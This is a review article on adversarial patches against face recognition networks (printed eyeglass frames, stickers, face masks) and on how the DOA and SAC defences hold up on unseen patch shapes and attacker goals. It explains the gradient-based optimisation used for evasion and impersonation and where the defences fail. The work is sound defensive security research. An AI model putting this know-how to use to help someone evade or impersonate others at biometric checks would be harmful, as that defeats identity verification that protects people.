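# Do patch defences for face recognition hold against unseen patch shapes and attacker goals?

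## What is a patch attack on face recognition, and what makes a shape or a goal unseen?

Face recognition is the automatic identification of people from images of their faces. Current systems use deep neural networks, and airports, banks and phone makers rely on them to verify identity. Anyone who can work out how such a network's output depends on each pixel can compute a change to the image that produces a wrong answer. An adversarial patch is the wearable form of this attack. The attacker restricts the change to one region of the image, such as the area that glasses, a sticker or a cloth face mask would cover, uses an optimisation procedure to choose the colours inside it, and prints the result.

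Designers have usually trained or tuned patch defences on one family of patch shapes, often rectangles, and on an attacker who only wants to go unrecognised. A real attacker can use another shape or try to pass for a particular person, so a defence's accuracy on the attacks it was built for may be a poor predictor of its accuracy on others.

Eyeglass-frame attacks date from October 2016, when *Accessorize to a Crime*, by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, described frames that let the wearer escape recognition or pass for someone else. The researchers printed the front of the frames on glossy paper with a desktop inkjet printer, for about 22 US cents, and fixed it to real glasses. The frames covered about 6.5% of a 224 by 224 image, or some 3,300 pixels. To help the pattern still work after being printed and photographed, they optimised it over many photographs of the wearer, shifted and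 rotated the frames slightly at every iteration, and penalised abrupt colour changes and colours the printer could not reproduce. Three of the researchers then wore the glasses indoors in front of a camera. Each escaped recognition in at least 80% of the images. When trying to pass for a randomly chosen other person, they succeeded in 16% to 100% of the images, depending on the wearer and the target.

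Attacks have since used a wider range of accessories. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 papers from 2016 to 2024, with attacks that use stickers, hats, glasses, face masks, infrared light and projected patterns. A newer survey, *Face De-Identification* (2026), includes a method that chooses a patch's position and pattern together, and another that searches over decorative styles for a face mask.

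### Closed-set and open-set recognition

In closed-set recognition, everyone the system must identify is in its training data, so the task is ordinary classification. A network for 100 people outputs 100 probabilities, one per person, and the person with the highest probability is the answer.

Open-set recognition has to handle people who were not in the training data. The network turns each face into a list of numbers, its features, and the system measures the distance between the features of a new photograph and a stored one. If the distance is below a threshold, the system accepts the two as the same person. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FACESEC*, set the threshold so that one in a thousand comparisons between different people would pass by mistake. Most deployed systems are open-set, but most of the experiments on unseen patch shapes use closed-set recognisers.

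### The attack as an optimisation

Let *x* be the photograph, *y* the wearer's true identity and *S* the recogniser. The patch region *M* is a grid the same size as the photograph, with a 1 at every pixel the attacker may change and a 0 everywhere else. The change is *δ*. The loss *ℓ* measures how badly the recogniser's output fits a given identity. The two research groups whose experiments matter most below both use the cross-entropy loss, which for a single identity is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to it. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

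Evasion is an attack that succeeds when the recogniser does not identify the wearer correctly. The attacker therefore raises the loss on the true identity:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \ell\big(S(x+M\odot\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

Impersonation succeeds only when the recogniser returns one chosen other person, with identity $y_t$. The attacker lowers the loss on that identity:

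$$\min_{\delta}\ \ell\big(S(x+M\odot\delta),\,y_t\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel, so the zeros in *M* remove any change outside the patch. The constant *ε* limits how much any colour value can change. The formulas come from Tong and colleagues, who call evasion "dodging". A successful impersonation is also a successful evasion, but an evasion need not be an impersonation. For open-set systems, they replace the loss with a distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity of two feature lists. The evading attacker increases the distance to a stored photograph of himself, and the impersonator reduces the distance to a stored photograph of the target.

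Researchers usually solve these problems by projected gradient descent, for which both groups cite *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). For evasion, the attacker starts from the clean photograph and computes the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each colour value inside the patch region would increase the loss. The attacker keeps only the gradient's sign and moves every value by the same small step in the direction that increases the loss. If a value is now further from the original than the cap allows, or outside the range of valid colours, the attacker moves it back to the nearest permitted value, which is the "projection" in the name. The attacker then repeats the calculation from the altered image, because the directions that increase the loss will have changed. For impersonation, the attacker runs the same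 loop with the target's identity in the loss, but moves the values in the direction that lowers it.

If colours are on a scale from 0 to 1, each step is 0.007 and the cap is 0.3, a value that always moves in the same direction reaches its limit after 43 steps. In a run of 100 steps, many values therefore have time to reverse direction. The algorithm that Tong and colleagues give for face masks also uses momentum, which carries part of the previous direction into each new step and keeps the search from jittering.

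Computing the gradient for this loop requires access to the recogniser's inner workings, and an attack with that access is called white-box. An attacker without it can run the loop on a substitute network and hope that the pattern transfers. Even a white-box attack may not find the best pattern, because gradient descent can stop at a mediocre solution. Sharif and colleagues note that it is certain to find the optimum only for a well-behaved class of problems that does not include neural networks. An attack may therefore fail because the recogniser is robust or because the search was poor.

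### What can be new at test time

Whether an attack is unseen depends on the defence. An attack with eyeglass frames is unseen for a defence trained on rectangles, but not for one trained on frames. A shape family is the rule that generates patch regions. For the defence trained on rectangles, a rectangle in a new corner of the face is a new region from a familiar family, while eyeglass frames are a new family. Generalising to new regions within a family is easier, so good results there do not show that a defence generalises to new families.

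An attack can differ from those a defence was trained on in at least eight ways: the patch's outline, area, position and number of pieces, the permitted pixel change, the attacker's goal, the attack algorithm, and the recogniser under attack. Papers tend to group the first four under "shape", but each can change the outcome on its own.

The effect of a patch's area is the easiest to demonstrate. In Sharif and colleagues' 2016 experiments, one of the three wearers failed to fool one of the networks in any image while he wore the standard eyeglass frames. When they enlarged the frames to about 10% of the image, he escaped recognition in 80% of the images. They suspected that the network associated glasses with this man, the only person in its training set who wore them.

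The position of the patch also matters. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) tested a patch worn on the attacker's forehead, trimming it from the top, from the bottom and down to a narrow central band, and found that the strip just above the eyebrows was critical. Tong and colleagues had described the forehead and cheeks as less important than the area around the eyes. These findings can both be right if the forehead matters mostly at its lower edge, but the result of a test with "a forehead sticker" would then depend heavily on exactly where the sticker sits.

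An attacker can use an optimiser to choose both the outline of a patch and the number of pieces. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025), which covers recognition from near-infrared cameras, optimises the centres and contours of several ink patches together, within a zone that excludes the eyes and mouth. No fixed catalogue of accessories can cover every shape such an attacker might produce. Defences differ in how much they assume about the patch, and some need an upper limit on its size or a count of its pieces.

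The permitted pixel change is limited by the cap *ε* and by how finely colours may vary from one pixel to the next. A printed sticker hides the skin beneath it, so Wang and colleagues write the attacked image as the patch inside the region and the original outside it. With a cap of 1, the additive formula above allows exactly the same images, because any colour can become any other. With a cap of 0.3, a mid-grey value of 0.5 can only move to between 0.2 and 0.8, and the face remains partly visible through the pattern. Glossy paper can reproduce finer colour variation than cloth.

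Changing the attacker's goal, the attack algorithm or the recogniser does not change the patch's geometry, but it can change the pattern inside the patch. An attacker who optimises towards one person's features may produce different colours from one who optimises away from his own. A stronger algorithm may find patterns that a plain gradient loop misses, and a different recogniser has different gradients. A defence that learned to detect patches by their texture could in principle fail after any of these changes, even on a shape that it handles well.

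Real accessories change several of these things at once. The 2016 glasses frames are a thin outline around the eyes, and the attacker can freely choose the colour of each of about 3,300 pixels, which gives nearly 10,000 adjustable numbers. The face mask of Tong and colleagues is a solid area over the nose, mouth and chin. Because cloth does not hold fine print, its colours form a grid of 16 by 8 cells, with only 384 adjustable numbers. The attack stretches this grid to 160 by 80 pixels, about a quarter of a 224 by 224 image, and then bends its left and right halves to fit the face. The mask therefore differs from the frames in outline, area, position and fineness of colour. Some of these differences help the attacker and others do not. The number of pieces, the goal and the recogniser can stay the same. If a defence stops the glasses but fails on the face mask, the gap is real, but the experiment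 cannot show whether the new outline, the larger area or the coarse blocks of colour caused it.

### The FACESEC and RADAP test beds

Most direct comparisons across shapes come from two closed-set test beds. One is FACESEC, an evaluation framework that Tong and colleagues published in 2021. The other is in *RADAP* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025; first preprint November 2023), which mainly presents a defence that finds the patch and covers it. Both draw their faces from VGGFace2, a public collection of 3.31 million photographs of 9,131 people. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) describes an earlier, smaller experiment that reused the 2016 frames for evasion on a recogniser for ten people.

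| | FACESEC (Tong and colleagues) | RADAP (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Images | 150 training, 30 validation and 1 test image per person | split 7:1:2 into training, validation and test |
| Image size | 224 × 224 | 112 × 112 |
| Patch regions | eyeglass frames, stickers, face mask | glasses, sticker, respirator, random rectangles, random blobs |
| Largest change per colour value (scale 0 to 1) | 1 (full range) | 0.3 |
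| Attack steps | 200 | 100 by default |
| Recognisers | VGGFace, FaceNet, ArcFace18, ArcFace50, ArcFace101 | MobileFaceNet, IResNet50, EfficientNet-B0, Swin-T |
| Reported figure | attack success rate | accuracy |

The stickers in FACESEC are rectangles on the two cheeks and the forehead that together cover about 20% of the image. For a defence trained on single rectangles, the shape is therefore familiar but the number of pieces is not. In impersonation tests, each person tries to pass for the next person on the list, such as person 12 for person 13, so nobody selects targets by difficulty.

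Each FACESEC rate is based on 100 photographs, one per person. A measured rate of 50% therefore has a sampling error of roughly ten percentage points either way, so only large gaps between shapes can be distinguished from chance. RADAP's test set is almost certainly much bigger. Liu and colleagues describe it by proportions, but VGGFace2 averages about 360 photographs per person, so a fifth of the images of 100 people would be around 7,000.

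RADAP's five kinds of region include randomly generated rectangles, which vary in position and size, and randomly generated blobs. To make the blobs, Liu and colleagues generate random noise, smooth it into light and dark areas, and keep the brightest portion as the patch region, which gives irregular islands that may have holes. The respirator is a similar garment to the FACESEC face mask, but the attack on it adjusts individual pixels while the FACESEC attack adjusts a coarse grid, so results on the two are not interchangeable.

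The two sets of figures also use slightly different scales. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that the recogniser still assigns to the wearer. For evasion, the attack success rate in FACESEC is one minus robust accuracy, so it is easy to convert between them. For impersonation, FACESEC reports the target success rate, which counts an attack as successful only when the recogniser returns the chosen target, whereas Liu and colleagues still report robust accuracy.

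In both test beds, a program paints the patch into a digital photograph instead of having a person wear it. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) notes that this is common in work on patches, and that real-world tests have mostly been limited and qualitative. Tong and colleagues argue that a digital attacker has fewer constraints than one who must print and wear the pattern, so a system that withstands the digital attack should withstand the physical one. This is reasonable for their own attacks, which may use the full range of colours. The argument is weaker for RADAP, whose simulated patches must stay within 0.3 of the skin colour underneath, because a printed patch does not have that limit.

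The attacks in FACESEC and RADAP usually defeat recognisers that have no defence. In FACESEC, white-box evasion succeeds on more than 90% of images for each of the three accessories and each of the five recognisers. In RADAP, a MobileFaceNet with ordinary training identifies 89.43% of clean faces. Under attack, this falls to 0% with glasses or a respirator, 0.04% with stickers, 5.51% with random blobs and 14.12% with random rectangles. The rectangles probably do less damage because some of them land on areas that give the network little information.

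In RADAP, what counts as unseen depends on how Liu and colleagues trained their patch segmenter, the network that marks where it detects a patch. They trained it on random blobs covering 2% to 30% of the image, made by projected gradient descent for evasion against MobileFaceNet. Impersonation, the paper's three other recognisers and its three other attack algorithms are therefore unseen, as are the glasses, stickers, respirator and rectangles. The random blobs in the test are new regions from the same family as the training blobs, although the paper lists them among the "unseen patch masks". They may well be a new family for the rival defences in the same table, which had different training or none. The paper compares goals, recognisers and attack algorithms separately, each across all five kinds of region, so their effects can be told apart. It does not separate the effects of an accessory's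 outline, area and position, which all change between glasses and a respirator.

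## Does training on adversarial rectangles protect against glasses, stickers and face masks?

Adversarial training can help a face recogniser withstand patches by retraining it on attacked photographs labelled with the wearer's true name. It adds nothing to the system in use, which has no patch detector and passes photographs to the network unaltered. Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA) is a version made for patches that trains only against small rectangles. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik introduced it in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, where it held up well against eyeglass frames. But in 2021 face masks defeated four of five DOA-trained networks, and in 2023 glasses and a respirator defeated another almost completely.

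### How DOA trains a recogniser

Adversarial training puts one optimisation inside another. The inner one is the evasion attack. The outer one adjusts the network's weights, written *θ*, to reduce the loss that the attack has just raised. For DOA the problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{(x,y)}\ \max_{M\in\mathcal{R},\ \delta}\ \ell\big(S_\theta(x+M\odot\delta),\,y\big)$$

where the sum runs over the training photographs and $\mathcal{R}$ contains every placement of a rectangle of one fixed size. The attacker in this formula chooses both where the rectangle goes and what colours fill it.

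The more common form of adversarial training changes every pixel by a small amount, whereas eyeglass frames change only a few pixels, by as much as the attacker likes. Wu and colleagues released comparison networks trained in the common way, with changes of up to 8 on the usual colour scale of 0 to 255. They also tried randomised smoothing, which classifies many copies of a photograph, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. Neither method gave much protection against three well-known physical attacks, so the researchers built a training attack shaped like a patch.

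For each training photograph, DOA goes through these steps:

1. Place a plain grey rectangle at each possible position and measure the network's loss there. Keep the position with the highest loss.
2. Fix the rectangle at that position and run projected gradient descent inside it. Any colour is allowed.
3. Adjust the network's weights so that it gives the wearer's true identity for the resulting image.

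The search for a position starts afresh each time, because the network's weak spots move as its weights change.

The grey rectangle saves computing time. A rectangle of 100 by 50 pixels has 21,875 possible positions in a 224 by 224 photograph, so running 50 steps of gradient descent at every one would take more than a million gradient computations. With the grey rectangle, the program runs the network once per position and then computes 50 gradients at the chosen position only. Wu and colleagues also give a faster search, which computes the gradient for every pixel and tries the grey rectangle only at a limited number of positions where the gradient is largest.

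Both searches are shortcuts. The most harmful place for an optimised pattern may not be where hiding the face does most harm, so DOA may train on rectangles weaker than the worst possible one.

Training on rectangles could help against glasses because all physical attacks, whatever the prop, alter a small part of the object and give the attacker a lot of freedom over what goes there. A rectangle that can sit anywhere and take any colours keeps only these two features. If a network can identify the wearer whichever part of the face the rectangle hides, the exact outline of a real patch should matter less. Wu and colleagues presented DOA as the first effective generic defence against such attacks. They also offered their DOA models for handwritten digits and small photographs of objects as a baseline against any patch attack.

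This reasoning is plausible, but the protection could fail in at least two ways. A single rectangle is compact, so a network might learn to resist it by relying on the rest of the face. Eyeglass frames surround both eyes, and stickers can sit on both cheeks and the forehead, which leaves the network less of the face to rely on. The rectangle also has a fixed area, so training does not prepare the network for a patch two or three times as large.

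### The original test: eyeglass frames and square patches

In the ten-person experiment with the 2016 eyeglass frames, the network trained on rectangles of 100 by 50 or 70 by 70 pixels, each covering about 10% of the image. The frames were a new shape for the network, but they covered 6.5% of the image, less than the rectangles did.

DOA did better against the eyeglass frames than the most robust versions of ordinary adversarial training and randomised smoothing. Tong and colleagues later reported an improvement of 80%, presumably meaning percentage points, because an undefended network is almost always wrong under this attack. So training on rectangles also helped against another shape, at least for one network, ten people and a thin accessory.

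A further test used a square patch, close in shape to the training rectangle, and changed its size. The patch was universal, meaning one pattern computed to work on many photographs. The network had trained on the 100 by 50 rectangle, with the exhaustive search for positions.

| Share of the image under the square patch | Approximate side, in pixels | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71 | 97.83% |
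| 20% | 100 | 81.24% |
| 25% | 112 | 24.19% |

The defence worked at the training size and at twice that size, but it lost 57 percentage points between a patch covering 20% of the photograph and one covering 25%. No test in this literature uses a shape closer to the training shape than a square, so the drop must be due more to size than to shape. Part of it may come from lost information, since a square half as wide and half as tall as the photograph can hide much of a face even when it is blank.

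The good results at the smaller sizes also need some caution, because a universal pattern is a weaker attack than one fitted to a single photograph. Tong and colleagues measured the difference on undefended networks. On VGGFace, the closest to the network in the original DOA experiment, eyeglass frames fitted to each photograph succeeded in 99% of cases, compared with 23% when 20 photographs had to share one pattern. A 10% square fitted to one person's photograph could therefore do more damage than the 97.83% suggests.

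Wu and colleagues released a second face network, trained on circles instead of rectangles, that could be used to test the effect of outline with area held almost constant. The circle is the largest that fits in an 80 by 80 square, so its area is about 5,030 pixels, against 5,000 for the 100 by 50 rectangle and 4,900 for the 70 by 70 square. If the circle and square networks were tested on the same accessories, the difference in their results would come mainly from the outline of the training patch. The paper reports no result for the circle network.

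### The 2021 re-test on five recognisers

FACESEC retrained all five of its closed-set recognisers with DOA and tested them against evasion attacks using glasses, stickers and the face mask. Tong and Vorobeychik, two of DOA's three inventors, co-wrote the paper, so a faulty implementation of DOA is unlikely to explain the results.

Face-mask attacks still succeeded in more than 70% of attempts on four of the five recognisers. The retrained VGGFace network identified more than 70% of the faces correctly under glasses and under stickers, but it was very vulnerable to face masks, a difference too large to be sampling error.

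The VGGFace results match those for square patches surprisingly well. Glasses covering 6.5% of the image and stickers covering about 20% left most faces recognisable, as did squares of 10% and 20%. The face mask, which covered about a quarter of the image, broke the defence, as did a square of that size. The mask did more damage than the glasses even though its outline is closer to the training shape, since it starts as a rectangle that the attack then bends. Patch area would be the obvious explanation if VGGFace were the only recogniser tested.

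Patch area alone cannot explain these results, because the two recognisers rank the patches in opposite orders. After DOA training, the success rate of face masks, the largest patch, fell from 100% to 24% on FaceNet, while glasses and stickers remained considerably more effective. Something about the recogniser or its training must also affect which patch sizes and positions cause trouble.

One possible explanation is how DOA chooses where to place the rectangle. It searches for the position that most harms the network being trained, so two recognisers can end up being trained with different parts of the face covered. If the grey rectangle usually covered the mouth for FaceNet and the eyes for VGGFace, the two networks would learn to resist different accessories. This is a guess, because Tong and colleagues do not report where the rectangles landed. Mapping the chosen positions for each network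 would be an easy way to check.

Alternatively, the attack on FaceNet may not have found the best pattern. The search for the mask's coarse colour grid differs from the search for glasses and may have worked less well here. Running a second attack algorithm, or the same one from several starting points, would show whether 24% is close to the real figure.

Face masks may also be a stronger attack whatever the defence. On undefended networks, the differences between accessories appear when the attacker's task is harder. When Tong and colleagues required one pattern to work on 20 photographs, face masks succeeded in 56% to 91% of cases across the five undefended recognisers, compared with 2% to 62% for glasses and 0% to 61% for stickers. DOA's weakness against face masks could therefore be partly due to the strength of the attack, and only the rest to a failure to generalise from rectangles.

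### DOA in the RADAP comparison

The lowest scores for DOA come from Liu and colleagues, who compared it and other defences with their own in 2023. They used MobileFaceNet, a compact recogniser for mobile devices. The table compares the ordinary network with the DOA version under evasion by projected gradient descent, and also gives results for three other attack algorithms. Auto-PGD is a refined version of projected gradient descent. TAP and RSTAM vary the image during the search so that the pattern is more likely to work on other recognisers.

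| Patch region | Ordinary training | DOA | DOA, Auto-PGD | DOA, TAP | DOA, RSTAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 0.00% | 3.15% | 12.42% | 4.00% | 13.34% |
| Sticker | 0.04% | 24.58% | 36.66% | 31.24% | 51.13% |
| Respirator | 0.00% | 1.20% | 15.18% | 2.36% | 13.59% |
| Random rectangles | 14.12% | 30.77% | 37.76% | 33.16% | 42.55% |
| Random blobs | 5.51% | 12.47% | 20.61% | 13.94% | 19.28% |

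DOA improved robust accuracy over ordinary training for each of the five regions, but by more than ten percentage points only for the sticker and the random rectangles. Accuracy on clean photographs fell from 89.43% to 80.07%, the lowest of any defence in the comparison. Under impersonation, which is harder for the attacker, DOA's robust accuracy was higher for all five regions.

Liu and colleagues describe the three other algorithms as stronger than plain projected gradient descent. Against DOA they were weaker than it in every case, so the low scores do not depend on an unusually powerful attack. TAP and RSTAM were probably weaker because they give up some strength against a known network to work better on unknown ones.

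Hidden facial features cannot account for the near-zero scores either. When the same researchers covered the exact patch region, an ordinarily trained MobileFaceNet still identified 64.23% of the faces with glasses and 61.95% of those with a respirator. The uncovered part of the face was therefore enough for most identifications, but DOA had not trained the network to rely on it when an adversarial pattern was present.

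The score on random rectangles is the most informative. These rectangles come from nearly the same shape family as DOA's training patches, yet the defence identified fewer than a third of the faces. The network may never have learned to resist rectangles properly, so its score of 3.15% on glasses is weak evidence on whether training on rectangles protects against glasses.

### What could explain the gap from the original results

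DOA worked well against eyeglass frames in the original experiment, but nearly all the eyeglass attacks succeeded against it in RADAP's experiment. The two set-ups differ in several ways.

The number of people rose from 10 to 100, so there were many more ways for the network to misidentify a face. This cannot be the whole reason, because VGGFace also had to distinguish 100 people in the 2021 re-test and still identified more than 70% of the faces with glasses.

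The recogniser changed from a VGG network to MobileFaceNet. Tong and colleagues had already found that the benefit of DOA varies widely between recognisers, and their FaceNet did poorly against glasses too. MobileFaceNet is compact, so it may also lack the capacity to learn both clean and attacked faces. The loss of more than nine points on clean photographs is consistent with that, although other faults in the training could also explain it.

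The photographs shrank from 224 by 224 pixels to 112 by 112. The original 100 by 50 rectangle would cover 40% of the smaller image instead of 10%, unless it was rescaled to about 50 by 25 pixels. Liu and colleagues do not give the size of their training rectangles, the search method, or the number of attack steps during training, so their training settings may have suited the smaller images poorly.

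By contrast, RADAP's cap of 0.3 on colour change ought to make its attack easier to resist than the rectangles in DOA training, which can take any colour. But a network trained only on solid, saturated patches may not handle RADAP's half-transparent ones as well. Nobody has tested how much this difference matters.

The glasses that two research groups draw may also differ in frame thickness, area and distance from the eyes. The 2016 experiments had already shown how much frame size matters.

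None of the three papers changes these factors one at a time, so the cause of the gap is unknown. The most useful missing figure is the accuracy of RADAP's DOA network on rectangles of the size it trained on. If that accuracy were high, the scores on glasses and respirators would show a failure to generalise to new shapes. If it were low, that would point to a problem with the training itself, and the comparison would not be a fair test of whether DOA generalises.

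Until someone measures it, the 2021 re-test is the better evidence on unseen shapes. One network in that re-test resists two accessories but fails on the third, so robustness to one patch need not extend to another. This also contradicts the idea that DOA is a generic defence, since a designer could not have predicted the face mask result from the glasses result alone.

### Later work

The three tests of DOA on faces date from 2019, 2021 and 2023. The RADAP figures above come from the preprint, not Liu and colleagues' 2025 journal version.

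More recent research has extended adversarial training against physical attacks to object detectors, which locate things such as people or cars in a scene. Earlier adversarial training for detectors had dealt only with patches, a limitation much like DOA's. *PBCAT* (2025) aims to cover a wider range of physical attacks, including adversarial textures, which need not stay inside a small region. Success on detectors would not settle the question for faces, because a recogniser has to do more than detect that a person is present. It has to tell that person from everyone else on its list, often by small differences around the eyes, nose and mouth that a patch can hide or alter.

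## Why do defences that find and cover the patch miss some shapes?

A defence can also try to cover the patch before the recogniser identifies the face. In Segment and Complete (SAC), a network marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch, and a program paints over them. In RADAP's tests, SAC protected well against stickers, random rectangles and respirators, but the recogniser still misidentified most faces with glasses or random blobs. The most likely cause is the step that extends the marked pixels to full squares. This step suits a compact patch, but it can hide most of the face when the patch is thin or scattered.

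### Marking the patch pixel by pixel

Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) designed SAC, described in *Segment and Complete*, for object detectors. (Jiang Liu, who led that work, is not the Xiaoliang Liu who led RADAP.) Some earlier defences located patches by a fixed rule, such as looking for unusually dense areas in a map of the pixels that most influence a classifier. SAC instead uses a segmenter that learns from examples to find patches. The segmenter is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image to capture the surroundings of each point and then restores it to full size. It gives every pixel a probability of being part of a patch, and SAC marks the pixels above 0.5.

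The researchers trained the segmenter in two stages. In the first, they attacked an object detector to make 55,000 images, each with a square patch of 100 by 100 pixels, and held back 5,000 for validation. The segmenter learned to reproduce the true patch region, with a cross-entropy loss at every pixel. Clean images replaced a random 30% of the attacked ones, so that it also learned to mark nothing when there was no patch. In the second stage, the researchers attacked the segmenter itself, using projected gradient descent to find patch colours that it failed to mark, and then trained it on those patches. The program chose where to put each patch, so nobody had to label the images.

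The second stage of the segmenter's training produces most of the improvement. The researchers measured each component on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, with patches of 100 by 100 pixels and an attack optimised against the detector and its defence together. They scored the detector by mean average precision, a standard measure of whether it finds the right objects in the right places. Under attack, the undefended detector scored 14.4%, against 49.0% on clean images. A segmenter with only the first stage of training raised the score to 18.7%, and the second stage raised it to 40.5%. Completing the marked pixels to squares brought it to 44.0%, a gain of only 3.5 points in a test where every patch was a square.

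### Completing the marked pixels to squares

An attacker may hide part of the patch from the segmenter, so shape completion tries squares of several sizes at every position in the image and measures how well each one matches the pixels the segmenter marked. On COCO, the squares had sides of 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 pixels.

The measure of agreement is the Hamming distance, which is the number of pixels on which two binary maps differ. Let $\hat M$ be the map of marked pixels and $Q$ a square with side $s$. SAC accepts the square if

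$$\frac{d_H(\hat M,Q)}{s^2}=\frac{s^2+|\hat M|-2\,|\hat M\cap Q|}{s^2}\le\gamma$$

where the bars count pixels and *γ* is a threshold below 1. It then covers every pixel of every accepted square, because any one of them might be the patch.

This guarantees that SAC covers the whole patch if the true patch region *M* is one of the squares on the list and the segmenter is wrong about no more than $\gamma s^2$ pixels. Under those conditions, *M* itself passes the test. For a square of 25 by 25 pixels and a threshold of 0.1, the segmenter can be wrong about up to 62 of the image's pixels. The guarantee does not limit how much of the face SAC also covers, or ensure that the recogniser then gives the right name.

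The threshold is hard to choose because no square passes if it is too low, and SAC covers a large area if it is too high. At 1, SAC would cover the whole image even with no marked pixels. Liu, Levine and colleagues start at 0.1 and raise the threshold in up to 15 steps, through 0.37, 0.56 and 0.69 to about 0.99. The search stops at the first threshold where any square passes, and the guarantee holds only for that threshold. If no square passes at any step, the completion step adds no cover.

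When the patch shape is unknown, SAC covers both the pixels its segmenter marked and the completed squares, so completion never uncovers a marked pixel. If the defence still fails, either the segmenter missed part of the pattern and no completed square covered it, or the cover hid too much of the face for recognition to work.

### Glasses and paired stickers, worked through

An eyeglass frame that fills 6.5% of a 112 by 112 photograph covers about 815 pixels. If the frame is 80 pixels wide and 30 high, and the segmenter marks it perfectly, the smallest square that contains it has 6,400 pixels. Of these, 5,585 are not frame, so the distance is 0.87. At the first threshold of 0.1, neither this square nor any other comes close to passing. The guarantee does not apply at any threshold, because a frame is not a square. If the search ended here, the defence would rely on the segmenter alone, which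 would be the best possible result because the marking is perfect.

But the search continues, and at the seventh step the threshold reaches 0.89 and the 80-pixel square passes, if this size is on the list. Every other 80-pixel square that contains the whole frame also passes, because sliding the square up or down does not change the distance. These squares form a band 80 pixels wide from the top of the photograph to the bottom. SAC would cover about 71% of the image to remove a patch that fills 6.5% of it, even though the segmenter made no mistake.

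Small squares cannot prevent this. The formula implies that a square can pass only if it contains more than half of the marked pixels, and a 25-pixel square placed on part of the frame never contains that many. If the list of sizes stopped at 25 pixels, no square would pass and SAC would cover only the frame. Whether the defence works against glasses could therefore depend on which sizes are listed.

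The same rule causes problems when there are several patches, even if each is a perfect square. Suppose there is a sticker of 20 by 20 pixels on each cheek, with 30 pixels between them. A square placed exactly on one sticker contains half of the marked pixels, so its distance is exactly 1 and it never passes. Only a larger square that reaches both stickers can pass, and it also hides the nose. Liu, Levine and colleagues used one patch per image, so this problem did not arise in their tests. Liu, Shen and colleagues, the RADAP group, identify the problem, and some of their tests include a variant of SAC that is given the number of patches in advance, which they note a defender would not normally know.

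### SAC's own test on unseen shapes

SAC's designers trained it only on squares, then tested it on rectangles, circles, diamonds, triangles and ellipses. Each shape had the same area as a square with sides of 50, 75, 100 or 125 pixels. They also applied the union rule and optimised the attacks against the whole defence. They report strong robustness for all five shapes, but the caption of their results chart mentions it only for rectangles, circles and ellipses. They give the scores by shape only in that chart. For square patches under the same kind of attack, SAC scored 43.6%, 44.0% and 39.2% on COCO at sides of 75, 100 and 125 pixels, while the undefended detector scored between 9.9% and 19.8%.

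Unlike the tests on glasses and face masks, this test varies the patch's outline but keeps its area constant. However, all five shapes are solid and in one piece. A perfectly marked circle with the same area as a 100 by 100 square has a distance of about 0.18 from that square, so it passes at the second threshold. The eyeglass frame in the example has a distance of 0.87. Good results on circles and ellipses are therefore weak evidence about glasses.

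The task also differs in what an oversized cover hides. The researchers noticed that when SAC fitted squares to other shapes, the cover could be larger than the patch. In a photograph of a street or a room, much of the extra cover may fall on background, but in a tightly cropped face it falls on features that distinguish one person from another.

### SAC's results on faces

The test of SAC on faces comes from RADAP's 2023 preprint, and the journal version gives the same figures. The table shows robust accuracy against evasion attacks that use projected gradient descent, with MobileFaceNet as the recogniser. Cutout trains the recogniser on photographs with random rectangles blanked out, so that it learns to handle missing parts.

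| Patch region | No defence, Cutout recogniser | SAC, ordinary recogniser | SAC, Cutout recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker | 0.05% | 82.21% | 90.66% |
| Random rectangles | 13.85% | 72.20% | 88.98% |
| Respirator | 0.00% | 48.92% | 79.24% |
| Glasses | 0.00% | 3.69% | 30.76% |
| Random blobs | 5.71% | 17.58% | 21.83% |

The last column holds the scores that Liu, Shen and colleagues use to compare SAC with other defences. Adapting the recogniser to blanked-out areas improves the score by 30 points for the respirator and 27 for glasses. SAC's designers had recommended something similar for object detectors, after finding that a detector could misclassify the black cover as a television or a suitcase.

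The Cutout recogniser identifies 92.97% of clean faces both with and without SAC. False alarms on ordinary photographs are therefore not a noticeable problem.

Larger patches do not explain the low scores. A respirator hides a bigger solid area than thin frames do, yet SAC scores 48 points higher on it. The gap between shapes also persists on RADAP's three other recognisers, where SAC's accuracy was 11.61% to 24.75% for glasses and 20.99% to 24.81% for blobs, but above 82% for the other three regions.

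How fair this comparison is depends on how Liu, Shen and colleagues set SAC up, but they do not state which patches its segmenter trained on, whether they retrained it on faces, which sizes of square SAC tried, or whether it used the union rule. They would have needed to rescale the original sizes, because a 125-pixel square does not fit into a 112-pixel photograph. The original segmenter also trained on patches of any colour, and in the original tests SAC became weaker when the cap on colour change was tighter, as RADAP's is.

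The high scores on stickers and rectangles suggest that the segmenter recognised RADAP's patterns well, but they cannot show that the square sizes suited glasses. The results are best read as those of one version of SAC, which better settings might improve.

### Missed pixels or too much cover?

When Liu, Shen and colleagues covered exactly the true patch region, the Cutout version of the recogniser still identified 88.70% of the faces with glasses, so something in SAC's marking or completion lowers the rate by about 58 percentage points.

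A comparison in RADAP suggests that completion is a cause. RADAP also tests a simpler defence, another U-Net trained on random rectangles with the ordinary cross-entropy loss and no completion step. With a recogniser trained on blob-shaped gaps, this defence reached 78.55% on glasses and 65.87% on random blobs, while SAC with the same recogniser reached 29.50% and 24.09%. A segmenter trained only on rectangles can therefore find most of a thin frame, or at least enough of it. How SAC's segmenter was trained is unknown, but if it was about as good, the completed squares caused most of the 49-point difference on glasses.

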